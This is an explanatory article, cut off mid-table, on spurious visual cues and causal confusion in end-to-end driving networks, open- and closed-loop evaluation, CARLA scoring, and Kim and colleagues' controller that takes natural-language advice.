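# Correcting spurious visual cues in end-to-end driving policies with language guidance

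## What is an end-to-end driving network, and what counts as a spurious cue?

An end-to-end driving network is a neural network that maps camera images, and sometimes other inputs such as the car's speed, directly to steering and speed or to a planned path. Conventional self-driving software divides the job among modules for perception, mapping and control, which engineers can test separately. An end-to-end network has a single set of learned parameters instead of these separate modules, and nobody specifies beforehand which objects in the scene should matter. The approach dates back to ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's 1988 road-following network, which learned by copying a driver, as many of its successors do.

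### Learning to drive from recordings

Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce the actions of human or expert drivers. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, it is ordinary supervised learning. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, start from a dataset of triples: an observation $o_i$ (the camera image), a navigation command $c_i$ (continue, straight, left or right, entered as a code and not as a sentence), and the action $a_i$ that the driver took. Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average error smallest:

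$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(F(o_i,c_i;\theta),\,a_i\big)$$

In this imitation loss, $F(o_i,c_i;\theta)$ is the network's predicted action, $\ell$ measures its distance from the recorded one, and $N$ is the number of examples. Codevilla and colleagues mostly use the squared difference in steering angle. *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (Kim, Misu and colleagues, 2019) sums the absolute errors in speed and steering, and adds terms that penalise oscillating predictions and drift in the car's heading. The expert can be a person, but in simulation it is often a program with access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian.

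This formula doesn't include the driver's reason for acting. If a driver brakes for a child at the kerb, the recording holds an image and a brake value, and the child is one patch of pixels among many. Any feature that helps predict the braking lowers the loss, whether or not the driver noticed it. Such features get into the data easily. In the simulated training images collected for *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026), the camera picked up green dots that the simulator had drawn along the lane as a debugging aid. A network could lower its loss by steering along the dots.

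### Spurious cues, causal confusion and distribution shift

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the driver's action in the training data but isn't the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Suppose the camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can fit the recordings well with the rule "brake when the light is on". On the road this rule fails completely, because the light now comes on only after the network brakes and so can't trigger the braking. A network of the same design, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked out, has to use something else that predicts braking, such as a pedestrian ahead.

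A feature is a cause of the expert driver's action if changing that feature alone would change the action. By this test, a pedestrian in the road is a cause of braking, but the dashboard light is not, because the expert would carry on as before if someone switched the light on by hand. De Haan and colleagues state this criterion in the notation of causal inference. A robust network needs $p(A \mid do(X))$, the probability of the expert's action $A$ when someone sets the scene $X$ from outside, rather than the $p(A \mid X)$ found in the recordings. The two differ because earlier states and actions influence both the present image and the present action. This common influence makes the light correlate with braking even though the light does not affect the driver's action.

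Causal confusion occurs when a network trained to imitate an expert treats a correlate of the expert's action as the cause of that action. De Haan and colleagues also call it causal misidentification. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on robot imitation, describes a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stood beside a bowl during training. The robot may track the bowl and ignore the cup, or it may infer the cup's position from the bowl's. Either way, it succeeds in every training scene but fails once someone moves the bowl.

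A spurious cue causes harm only under distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. A situation outside the training data is called out of distribution. Without a shift, the correlation still holds, so checking the network's error on held-out frames from the same recordings will not reveal the problem. Some shifts come from the world, such as a new town or unfamiliar weather. Others come from the network itself. Training minimises error on the states the expert visited, but a deployed network visits the states its own actions lead to, and a small steering error can put the car at an angle to the lane that no demonstration contains.

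Kieto gives the usual bound, due to Ross and Bagnell. If the network errs at a rate of $\epsilon$ per step on the states the expert visits, its extra cost over $T$ steps can grow as fast as $T^2\epsilon$. The growth is quadratic because the network can make a mistake at any of the $T$ steps, and one mistake may spoil all the steps after it. At 20 decisions a second, a minute of driving is 1,200 steps. The bound is a worst case and applies to imitation in general, with or without a spurious cue.

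### Two different faults

A network can err by relying on an irrelevant feature of the scene, such as the dashboard light, or by neglecting a relevant one. Kim and colleagues report that networks trained only to imitate "under-attend" to pedestrians, because pedestrians predict the driver's behaviour less well than a stop light or an intersection does. A pedestrian in the road is a good reason to brake, but if the driver's behaviour depends on a pedestrian in only a few recorded frames, ignoring pedestrians adds little to the network's average error.

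The faults often occur together. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen at intersections. If other cars brake mostly at intersections in the training data, a network may learn to slow down for the intersection itself. It would then slow needlessly at an empty intersection (reliance) and react sluggishly to a car that brakes mid-block (neglect).

Relying on an irrelevant cue and neglecting a relevant one are separate faults, and correcting one may not correct the other. A network that stops using the dashboard light may switch to another correlated cue instead of learning to use the pedestrian. The two faults also produce different results in a masking test, in which an experimenter removes or hides an object in the input and checks whether the network's decision changes. If hiding an irrelevant object changes the decision, the network relied on that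 object, and if hiding a pedestrian who should make the car stop changes nothing, the network neglected the pedestrian.

### What an attention map shows

Many of the networks discussed below produce an attention map, a set of weights over regions of the image that researchers display as a heat map. In the design of Kim and colleagues a convolutional network first divides the image into a grid of $l$ regions and computes a feature vector $x_i$ for each. A smaller network then scores every region, using its features and a running memory of the previous frames, and a softmax function converts the scores into weights $\alpha_i$ with

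$$0\le \alpha_i\le 1,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{l}\alpha_i=1.$$

The controller receives the products $\alpha_i x_i$ instead of the raw features, so a region with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the later layers.

Because the attention weights sum to one, more weight on the traffic light means less on everything else. On a grid of 200 regions, an even spread would give each region 0.005, so a weight of 0.05 on a pedestrian is ten times the average but still leaves 95% of the attention elsewhere. Kim and colleagues claim only that attended regions have a "potential causal effect" on the output, since later layers may make little use of what they receive. A bright spot on the pedestrian in a heat map shows that the information was available to the controller, but it takes a masking test or an equivalent to show that the decision depended on it.

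### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test runs the network on recorded data and compares its predicted actions with the recorded ones, so its errors never change what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the network drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions determine its next observations.

Open-loop testing is cheap, safe and possible on real footage, which is why so much published work depends on it, but it is a poor guide to how well a network drives. In the 2018 study, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks, measured each one's steering error on recorded driving, and then let them drive in a simulated town that none had trained in. Among the better half of the networks by steering error, the correlation between squared steering error and the rate of completed trips was only 0.39 in absolute value. Narrowing the range in this way tends to lower a correlation, but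 those are the networks a developer would be choosing between. Two of the networks had similar prediction error, yet one completed most of its trips and the other crashed in every trial, typically by mistiming a turn or taking it in the wrong direction.

In a later and wider test, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) compared 82 network variants on 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 km, and counted collisions and traffic violations. The two error measures that Codevilla and colleagues had recommended correlated with trip completion at about 0.65 in the earlier work, but with overall driving quality at only 0.22 and 0.56 in this test. The two studies measured different outcomes, so these correlations are not directly comparable.

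Aich and colleagues give three reasons for the mismatch. First, recorded driving is nearly all uneventful, so an average over it hides the rare dangerous moments. Second, distance from the recorded path is a crude measure of safety, because a metre to the left counts the same as a metre to the right even if there is a truck on one side. Third, small errors compound in closed loop.

The first two reasons are easy to see in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving on which many planners compete. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of it is driving straight ahead. They then built a planner that received no camera input, only the car's velocity, acceleration and heading angle and a driving command. The standard scores ranked it with the best planners. Its predicted path lay on average 0.35 m from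 the recorded one, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a leading camera-based planner. Li and colleagues also counted how often the predicted paths crossed the edge of the road. On that measure the planner without cameras did worse, at 2.93% against 2.47% for VAD and 1.59% for UniAD, another camera-based system.

A gap between open-loop and closed-loop results does not by itself prove causal confusion. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the gap to causal confusion, but compounding error alone can produce one. Closed-loop tests also have limits, because simulated traffic may behave unrealistically and people often design the scenarios by hand (*DriveE2E*, 2025). Their results also depend on what other traffic is present. Kieto's network drove for hours without a collision, but there were no other vehicles in the town.

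### CARLA and the driving score

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with towns, traffic, pedestrians and adjustable weather. In 2019, Codevilla, López and colleagues described it as an emerging standard for driving research in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Some CARLA tests report a plain success rate. Their NoCrash benchmark counts a trip as a success if the car reaches its goal in time without a collision.

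The public CARLA leaderboard uses a driving score instead. For each route $i$ it multiplies the percentage of the route completed, $R_i$, by an infraction penalty $P_i$ between 0 and 1, and the final score is the average of $R_iP_i$ over all routes. The penalty has changed over time. With $n_j$ infractions of type $j$, CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and its *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define it respectively as

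$$P_i=\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}\qquad\text{and}\qquad P_i=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}.$$

The table works out the score for a car that completes its route and commits one type of infraction, once or three times.

| Infraction | $p_j$ (1.0) | $c_j$ (2.1) | One, 1.0 | One, 2.1 | Three, 1.0 | Three, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 60.0 | 58.8 | 21.6 | 32.3 |
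| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 27.5 | 35.7 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 34.3 | 45.5 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 51.2 | 57.1 |

The versions of the scoring formula give similar results for a single infraction but diverge as infractions accumulate. The CARLA Leaderboard organisers changed the formula in March 2025 because entrants had discovered that they could score higher by stopping early. Under the multiplicative rule, a car that runs a red light in every tenth of the route scores 10.3 if it stops after 30% of the distance and 2.8 if it finishes. Under the new rule, it scores 13.6 for stopping at that point and 20 for finishing. Version 2.0 also multiplied penalties, and *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a best score of 6.8 out of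 100 under that version. Some recent work, including *SimLingo* (2025), still uses the multiplicative form, so a driving score means little unless the version and routes are known.

The score can also be the same for failures that a passenger would want to tell apart. A car that drives half its route perfectly and then stops for good gets 50, and so does a car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian.

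### Where language comes in

Language can enter a driving system as advice to the controller, general rules used in training, an instruction, or the model's own rationale. Kim and colleagues divide advice into stimulus-driven advice, which is about what to notice ("there is a pedestrian crossing"), and goal-oriented advice, which is about what to do ("drive slow in a school zone"). An instruction requests a particular manoeuvre or destination from a model built to carry it out. A rationale is text the model writes about the scene and its decision, before or alongside the action.

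Driving networks that take instructions or give rationales are mostly vision-language-action (VLA) models. These build on a vision-language model pretrained on large amounts of text and images, and they output actions, often with text that explains them. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the name to RT-2, a robot model that Google announced in 2023. RT-2 took a written request and a camera image and output a string of numbers that set a target position for the robot's arm. It repeated this with the same request and a new image until the task was done. A driving VLA model instead outputs steering and speed, or a planned path.

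## Which wrong cues do driving networks rely on, and how do we know?

Suppose a network learns from 1,000 training clips. The driver stops at an intersection in 495 of them, stops for a pedestrian between intersections in 5, and drives on open road without stopping in the other 500. The rule "stop when the scene looks like an intersection" is wrong on 5 clips, or 0.5%. If the car then drives in a district where it meets 100 pedestrians crossing between intersections and 100 green lights, the rule is wrong all 200 times, because the car drives on towards every pedestrian and stops at every green light.

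Testing on held-out clips would often miss the problem. If an engineer tests the network on 100 new clips from the same source, there is about a 60% chance that none of them shows a pedestrian between intersections, and the rule then gets a perfect score. Training also does little to favor a better rule, since "stop for a red light or a person in the way" lowers the error by only half a percentage point. Real recordings do contain green lights, and real failures are seldom this clear-cut, so researchers need experiments to find out which cues a network has learned.

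Experiments from 2017 to 2023 identified the main wrong cues that driving networks rely on. Newer designs have replaced most of the networks tested, but researchers still use the same kinds of test.

### More input, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues, who gave the dashboard-light example in 2019, tested whether extra information can make an imitating network worse. They used five standard control problems, which were a car that must rock its way out of a valley, a one-legged hopping robot and three Atari games. For each problem, they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations. One saw the ordinary input, and the other also saw the expert's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both networks reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. When they had to act for themselves, the network with the extra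 information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's held-out moves better than the other network but scored lower in play.

The design is clean because only the added number differs, but it is artificial because the experimenters planted the cue. For driving, de Haan and colleagues cite results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in the video game GTA V from an overhead view, one of which also received the car's past positions. That network predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (lower is better) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance, 144.92 against 268.95, and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The gap in distance is stronger evidence than the gap in collisions, which varied widely between runs, with standard deviations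 of 5.72 and 2.55. The result is consistent with causal confusion but doesn't prove it, because the past positions also carried useful information and the comparison doesn't separate that from the misleading part.

### Copying the previous action

A record of the recent past can do harm, according to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the network can easily recover the last action from its input. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the recorder stores ten steps a second. The rule "repeat the last action" is right at about 299 of the 300 steps and wrong only when the driver releases the brake. A network that has learned this rule fits the recording almost perfectly, but on the road it keeps waiting after the light turns green because it is now repeating its own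 braking.

Withholding past actions from a network doesn't remove the cue. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that networks commonly learn to recover past actions from a sequence of images, because changes between frames reveal what the car has been doing. Networks given these sequences had lower error than single-frame networks on both training and held-out recordings, but performed poorly when they had to act.

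The same rule can also make a network overlook something important. In a case described in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), a pedestrian appears and the expert brakes at once, but the copying network continues its previous action and brakes late or not at all. It fails because it relies on its own last action, not because it saw too few pedestrians in training. Removing the history altogether creates another problem, because a single frame does not show how fast the car ahead is moving.

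### The car that stays stopped

Codevilla and colleagues (2019) found a related failure, which they call the inertia problem, in networks that received no past frames or speeds. Their network received one image, the navigation command and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary, because most frames that show one come from the middle of a wait. Low speed therefore predicts "no throttle", and the network stops too often and has trouble starting again.

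They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving from one simulated town and tested them on NoCrash. A trip counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without touching the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. The appendix gives the outcomes for the town without other traffic:

| Test condition | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Timeout, 10 h | Timeout, 100 h |
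|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| New weather | 98.7% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| New town | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town and new weather | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |

The jump from 4% to 42% occurs in only one of the four conditions. In the new town with familiar weather, timeouts became rarer with more data. Chance in training may also have contributed. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in the random seed, and found that one tended to hit other vehicles while the other tended to stop for no good reason. A further set of networks without pretraining provides better support for the trend, since their inertia failures still rose with more data when averaged over four training runs.

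In the new town and weather, the network with 100 hours of data crossed 78% of the traffic lights on red, against 64% for the network with 10 hours, so it had not simply become more cautious. It was also worse at reaching its goal in time. An extra training task, predicting the car's speed from the image, reduced the inertia problem but did not eliminate it.

Codevilla and colleagues also noticed a visual bias in their networks, which reacted better to other vehicles when the model and colour were common in the training data. A network that has seen mostly one kind of car can learn to brake in response to that car's appearance, even though colour should not affect braking.

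### Planning from the car's own motion

The same problem also appeared in recordings of real traffic. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that received the car's past path, velocity and similar readings, but no camera or laser-scanner data. Its planned positions were on average about 20% closer to the recorded ones than those of planners that used such data. Li and colleagues' planner used neither camera data nor the past path.

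A blind planner's good score shows that the test can be passed without looking at the road, but not that planners with cameras ignore them. Li and colleagues separately conclude that camera-based planners that also receive the car's own motion tend to rely mainly on that motion and make too little use of what they perceive. The recordings make this more likely because, on a straight road with light traffic, the car's current velocity is an excellent guide to its motion over the next three seconds, and a planner gains little by working out what the other cars are doing.

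### Which cues are visual?

Current networks often also receive a target point, a position some way ahead on the intended route, which can mislead them. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), following these points is easier than interpreting the camera image, so a network may steer towards a point even if it lies off the road. The table sorts the cues by how they reach the network.

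| Cue | Visual? | What it predicts in training | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard brake light | Yes | Braking | The network has to start the braking itself |
| Look of an intersection | Yes | Slowing down | Green lights; pedestrians elsewhere |
| Familiar type of vehicle | Yes | Braking for traffic | Unfamiliar vehicles |
| Previous action | Partly: several frames reveal it | The same action again | Any moment that calls for a change |
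| The car's own speed | No | Keeping that speed, or staying stopped | Traffic ahead slows; the light turns green |
| Target point | No | Steering towards it | The point lies off the road |

Hiding part of the image can reveal that a network relies on a visual cue, but testing whether it relies on the speed reading requires changing that number while leaving the image alone. Advice such as "watch the pedestrian" addresses what the network takes from the image, so the speed reading still reaches the controller unchanged.

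### Why an attention map does not prove reliance

An attention map alone is not enough to show which visual cues a driving network relies on, as Kim and Canny (2017) showed in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. They trained a network to predict steering from about 16 hours of real driving, mostly on highways in clear daylight. The network spread its attention over a grid of 10 by 20 image regions. On recordings from the company Comma.ai, it was about as accurate as a similar network without attention, with an average steering error of 2.44 to 2.56 degrees, depending on a training setting, compared with 2.54.

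They then tested the bright areas of the map one at a time. The procedure scatters 500 random points over the map, with more points where attention is higher, and groups neighbouring points into "blobs". It draws an outline around each blob, sets every pixel inside to zero and runs the network again. The blob stays on the map only if the steering prediction gets worse.

By this test, 62% of the blobs in the Comma.ai recordings and 58% in a smaller highway collection had no causal effect on the steering. Kim and Canny suggest that attention works as a first pass, selecting everything that might matter for later layers to evaluate. Their network attended to trees and bushes in parts of the image where road signs often stand, much as a person notices something at the edge of vision before looking at it directly.

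Kim and Canny use "spurious" for the discarded blobs, which attract attention without affecting the steering and so do no harm. The dashboard light is spurious in a different sense, because it does affect the output. Their masking test would keep it, since hiding the light changes the braking. The test therefore shows that a network used a region, but not whether the region was a good reason to act. Judging that requires outside knowledge of why a competent driver would brake or turn.

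Masking can also miss a cue when another cue carries the same information. If the left and right lane markings are redundant, hiding either one may change nothing, although the network depends on having one of them. The network also never saw black patches in training, so a changed output may be a reaction to the patch itself. Kim and Canny measured the loss of accuracy against the human driver, so they would miss a region that shifts the steering without making it less accurate. Their network only steered, and they left out frames in which the car was moving slower than one metre per second, so the 62% figure is not evidence about stopping for pedestrians.

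Despite this warning, Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention*, present attention weights as a visual explanation of what leads to a steering prediction. Their network weighs 48 overlapping boxes, eight of which each cover half the image. A high weight on one of these large boxes cannot identify a specific object, and Kim and Canny's result suggests it might not reflect any effect on the steering. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding ordinary attention to a driving network called ChauffeurNet produced maps too vague and sprawling to make the network easier to interpret.

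### Do current planners still rely on wrong cues?

Researchers working on recent systems say that driving networks rely on wrong cues. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes poor closed-loop driving to causal confusion, and Tang and colleagues, who propose a training method to counter it, argue that planners such as UniAD and VAD still learn correlations instead of causes. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists the expert's previous action, the car's own motion and the target point as shortcuts that learned planners use. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) raise the same concern about models that reason in words, because masking irrelevant objects changed decisions at a rate comparable to masking relevant ones. Most of these statements introduce a proposed fix, and researchers proposing a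 fix have an interest in the problem being real, so measurements deserve more weight.

Current training methods provide some indirect evidence. KE:SAI, which released an openly documented driving network in November 2026, withholds the car's speed and the target points early in training because it expects the network to rely on them otherwise. With the same computing budget, a planner that first learned without target points did better than one that had them from the start. For speed, KE:SAI describes the old copying problem, in which the car holds its speed and brakes too late when the vehicle in front slows down.

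Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) provide a more direct measurement in *Driving on Memory*. They replaced the current camera view of DrivoR, a leading camera-based planner, with stored impressions of the same place from earlier drives. The planner received up to ten of these memories, all recorded within 20 metres of the car, along with the car's velocity, its acceleration and a driving command. The memories contained information about the road layout and how busy the place usually was, but not about where other cars and pedestrians were now or whether a light was red.

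The test was NAVSIM, a benchmark designed, after the problems with nuScenes, to leave out trivial scenes. In its first version, the planner is given one real moment and produces a four-second path that it can't revise. A simulation scores that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score, out of 100, combines avoiding collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

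| Planner | Sees the current scene | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | No | 20.7 |
| Small network, own motion and command only | No | 66.4 |
| DrivoR without cameras or memories | No | 72.9 |
| UniAD | Yes | 83.4 |
| DrivoR with memories | No | 91.1 |
| DrivoR | Yes | 93.7 |
| Human driver | Yes | 94.8 |

A planner given only the car's own motion no longer scores best on NAVSIM, so the benchmark closed the loophole that Zhai and colleagues found. But a planner that also has a memory of the street scores within 2.6 points of the full planner and well ahead of UniAD, which has cameras. Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes where this planner stopped correctly at a red light it could not see. In most of them, the car was already braking when the test began, so the planner only had to keep braking. It also drove more cautiously than the full planner, especially where traffic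 is usually dense, and a slow car meets few other road users in four seconds.

This finding is again about the test, because Löwens and colleagues retrained DrivoR to work from memories, and the ordinary version may well respond to the traffic it sees. They also divided the data geographically to check whether camera-based planners had memorised particular places, and found no evidence that they had. On two closed-loop tests, Bench2Drive and RealEngine, the planner with memories fell much further behind than on NAVSIM. Bench2Drive has longer routes, and the car's initial motion there provides no clues. A high NAVSIM score therefore cannot rule out reliance on the car's own motion, but a high Bench2Drive score is better evidence against it.

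To find out what a particular planner uses, someone has to intervene on it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, did so with SparseDrive, a planner that represents each detected object by a vector called a query. With $Q$ for the full set of queries and $e$ for the car's own state, they remove object $i$ and measure how far the planned path $f$ moves:

$$r_i=\lVert f(Q,e)-f_{\setminus i}(Q,e)\rVert_2$$

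A large $r_i$ means the plan depends on the object. To judge whether it should, Guo and colleagues compute a second number from the geometry of the scene:

$$\rho_i=c_i\cdot\max(\pi_i,\tau_i)\cdot\omega_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the detector's confidence, $\pi_i$ measures how much the object or its predicted movement overlaps the car's path, $\tau_i$ increases as the time to collision gets shorter, and $\omega_i$ is a weight for the type of object. An object with a large $r_i$ and a $\rho_i$ near zero changes the plan even though, by this measure, it cannot affect the car. Kim and Canny's test lacked this outside judgement of whether an object matters.

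SparseDrive did fairly well on average, with physically relevant objects having 9.5 times the influence of irrelevant ones. In some frames, however, the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as much as a genuine cause did. In one frame, the planner depended heavily on the car ahead, as it should, but about as heavily on several objects beside the road. When Guo and colleagues suppressed those objects, the planned path was no longer needlessly cautious. Suppressing such objects across the benchmark changed the planner's standard open-loop scores by less than 0.1 m, so those scores alone would not have revealed the effect.

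How much of this counts as error depends on the formula for $\rho_i$. A person standing still at the kerb, outside the car's path, scores zero, but a careful driver might well slow down for them, so some of the "irrelevant" influence could be caution. Guo and colleagues also tested their method on an artificial benchmark where they had fixed in advance which objects mattered. It identified the wrong dependencies with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of 0.92, against 0.50 for the next-best method. Real street scenes don't have such labels. The measurement also holds $e$ constant, so it cannot detect whether a planner relies on its own speed.

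## Can a sentence of advice change where the network looks?

If a driving network overlooks pedestrians because they rarely affected the driving in its training recordings, a person could tell it to watch for them. Kim and colleagues tried this in 2019 and, by their account, built the first real-time neural driving controller that takes advice in ordinary language. Earlier advice-taking programs, such as one for simulated robot soccer, first translated the advice into formal rules.

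Advice about what to notice helped the controller predict recorded speeds, and most of that gain remained when Kim and colleagues withheld the advice during testing. But they did not measure how often a sentence shifted the controller's attention to the object it mentioned, and part of the gain may come from sentences that revealed what the driver did.

### How the sentence enters the controller

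The controller consists of an image encoder, a text encoder and a recurrent network that carries memory from one video frame to the next. Ten times a second, the image encoder turns a camera image into a grid of 12 by 20 regions and describes each region with 64 numbers. Each number, or channel, measures how strongly a particular visual pattern appears in that region. The text encoder processes the advice word by word and compresses it into a single vector $u$, also of 64 numbers, which stays the same while the advice applies.

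The controller combines the two by element-wise multiplication, written $\odot$, so each number in $u$ scales the corresponding channel in every region. Suppose the first channel responds to pedestrians and the second to lane markings (real channels are rarely this distinct), and the advice "there is a pedestrian crossing" produces $u=(1.5,\,0.5)$. A region containing both, with features $(0.8,\,0.6)$, becomes $(1.2,\,0.3)$. A region with only lane markings, $(0,\,0.6)$, becomes $(0,\,0.3)$. The advice strengthens the pedestrian signal where there is one, but multiplication cannot create a signal where the image encoder found none. The advice also contains no coordinates, so the controller still has to find the pedestrian in the image.

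At frame $t$, the published equations compute the attention weight of region $i$ and the features that the controller then uses as

$$\alpha_{t,i}=\operatorname{softmax}_i\, f_{\text{attn}}(x_{t,i},\,h_{t-1}),\qquad c_{t,i}=(\alpha_{t,i}\,x_{t,i})\odot u.$$

Here $x_{t,i}$ is the region's feature vector, $f_{\text{attn}}$ is the small network that scores regions, and $h_{t-1}$ is the controller's memory after the previous frame. The output layers predict speed and steering from the vectors $c_{t,i}$ and the updated memory $h_t$.

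The advice vector $u$ does not appear in the formula for $\alpha_{t,i}$, so a sentence can change attention only through the controller's memory. The sentence alters what the controller stores at one frame, and that stored state alters the attention weights at the next. This delay hardly matters in practice, since a 20-second clip has 200 frames and only the first attention map is unaffected by the sentence. However, the paper's description is not entirely consistent. In one passage, the controller receives features already multiplied by $u$, which would let the sentence affect attention immediately.

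A sentence can also change the predicted speed or steering without moving attention, because $u$ multiplies the features after the attention step too. Kim and colleagues included this second route on purpose, since advice such as "go straight" names no object to look at. It matters more than the first route for interpreting the results, because a lower prediction error with advice does not by itself show that the network looked anywhere new.

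Passengers will not always give advice, so the controller also has to work without it. Kim and colleagues therefore added a second copy of the training data, replacing every sentence with a "none" token, which means that no advice is available. They call the inputs advice rather than commands because a passenger may not be watching the road.

### The Honda advice dataset

To train the controller, Kim and colleagues needed driving video paired with advice. They took 5,675 clips, averaging 20 seconds each, from a Honda dataset that Ramanishka, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Toward Driving Scene Understanding*. The dataset contains 104 hours of driving in the San Francisco Bay Area, recorded from a car with cameras and other sensors. The clips total over 32 hours, mostly of city driving, and each contains one or two events such as a lane change or a stop.

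Annotators wrote the advice after these drives, watching each clip and describing it from the point of view of a driving instructor. They wrote separately about what the driver was doing and what the driver should pay attention to, producing 25,549 action descriptions and 20,080 attention descriptions, or about eight sentences per clip.

Kim and colleagues then turned the descriptions into advice by changing the grammar. The action description "The driver went straight and stopped at an intersection" became the goal-oriented advice "Go straight and stop at an intersection." For stimulus-driven advice, they only changed the tense, so that "There was a pedestrian" became "There is a pedestrian." A second annotator corrected spelling and grammar.

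### What happened to the errors

Kim and colleagues compared their controller with two networks that take no advice. All three used the same image encoder and were trained on the same error measure. The table gives the median error against the human driver's recorded speed and steering-wheel angle.

| Training | Advice during testing | Speed error (km/h) | Steering error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
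| No advice, no attention or memory | None | 6.88 | 4.63 |
| No advice, with attention and memory | None | 3.98 | 3.92 |
| Goal-oriented advice | Goal-oriented | 4.25 | 3.53 |
| Stimulus-driven advice | Stimulus-driven | 3.28 | 3.78 |
| Both kinds | Goal-oriented | 3.78 | 3.54 |
| Both kinds | Stimulus-driven | 3.78 | 3.78 |

The second row is the fair comparison because that network differs from the advice-taking ones only in lacking the advice. Stimulus-driven advice lowered the speed error by 18% and the steering error by 4%. Goal-oriented advice lowered the steering error by 10% but raised the speed error by 7%, to 4.25. That increase contradicts Kim and colleagues' claim that all their advice-taking models predicted control better than the networks without advice.

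They explain the pattern by what the sentences contain. Goal-oriented advice often states a direction, which helps with steering, whereas stimulus-driven advice mentions red lights, stop signs and other reasons to change speed. That is plausible, but the results for the network trained on both kinds of advice don't fit it well. That network's median speed error was 3.78 km/h with either kind, and the quartiles were nearly identical.

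These gains are also modest compared with those from other design choices. In the same study, training on both kinds of advice cut the network's speed error from 3.98 to 3.78 km/h, and replacing its five-layer image encoder with the deeper Inception v3 cut it further, to 2.89 km/h. The study does not report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so a steering difference of 0.14 degrees could easily be chance, but this is less likely for the 0.70 km/h reduction in speed error from stimulus-driven advice.

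### Keeping the attention without the sentence

A network that attends to pedestrians only when someone mentions them would still be dangerous. Kim and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training loss that pulls the attention map without advice towards the map with advice. They call this internalising the advice. For each frame, the controller produces both maps, and the penalty is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of weights that sum to one departs from another:

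$$\mathcal{L}_a=\lambda_a\sum_t\sum_{i=1}^{l}\alpha^{w}_{t,i}\,\ln\frac{\alpha^{w}_{t,i}}{\alpha^{wo}_{t,i}}$$

The superscripts $w$ and $wo$ stand for "with" and "without" advice, and $\lambda_a$ sets the strength of the penalty. Kim and colleagues chose $\lambda_a = 50$ after searching over candidate values.

Take an image with four regions, where a pedestrian stands in the first and a traffic light hangs in the second. With the advice "there is a pedestrian crossing", the attention weights are $(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.1,\,0.1)$. Without it, they are $(0.1,\,0.5,\,0.2,\,0.2)$. The divergence is

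$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2}\approx 0.805-0.153-0.069-0.069\approx 0.51\text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the pedestrian's region, which the network underweights without advice. The next table keeps the map with advice fixed and varies the map without it.

| Attention without advice | Divergence (nats) |
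|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.59, 0.20, 0.20) | 1.61 |
| (0.10, 0.50, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.51 |
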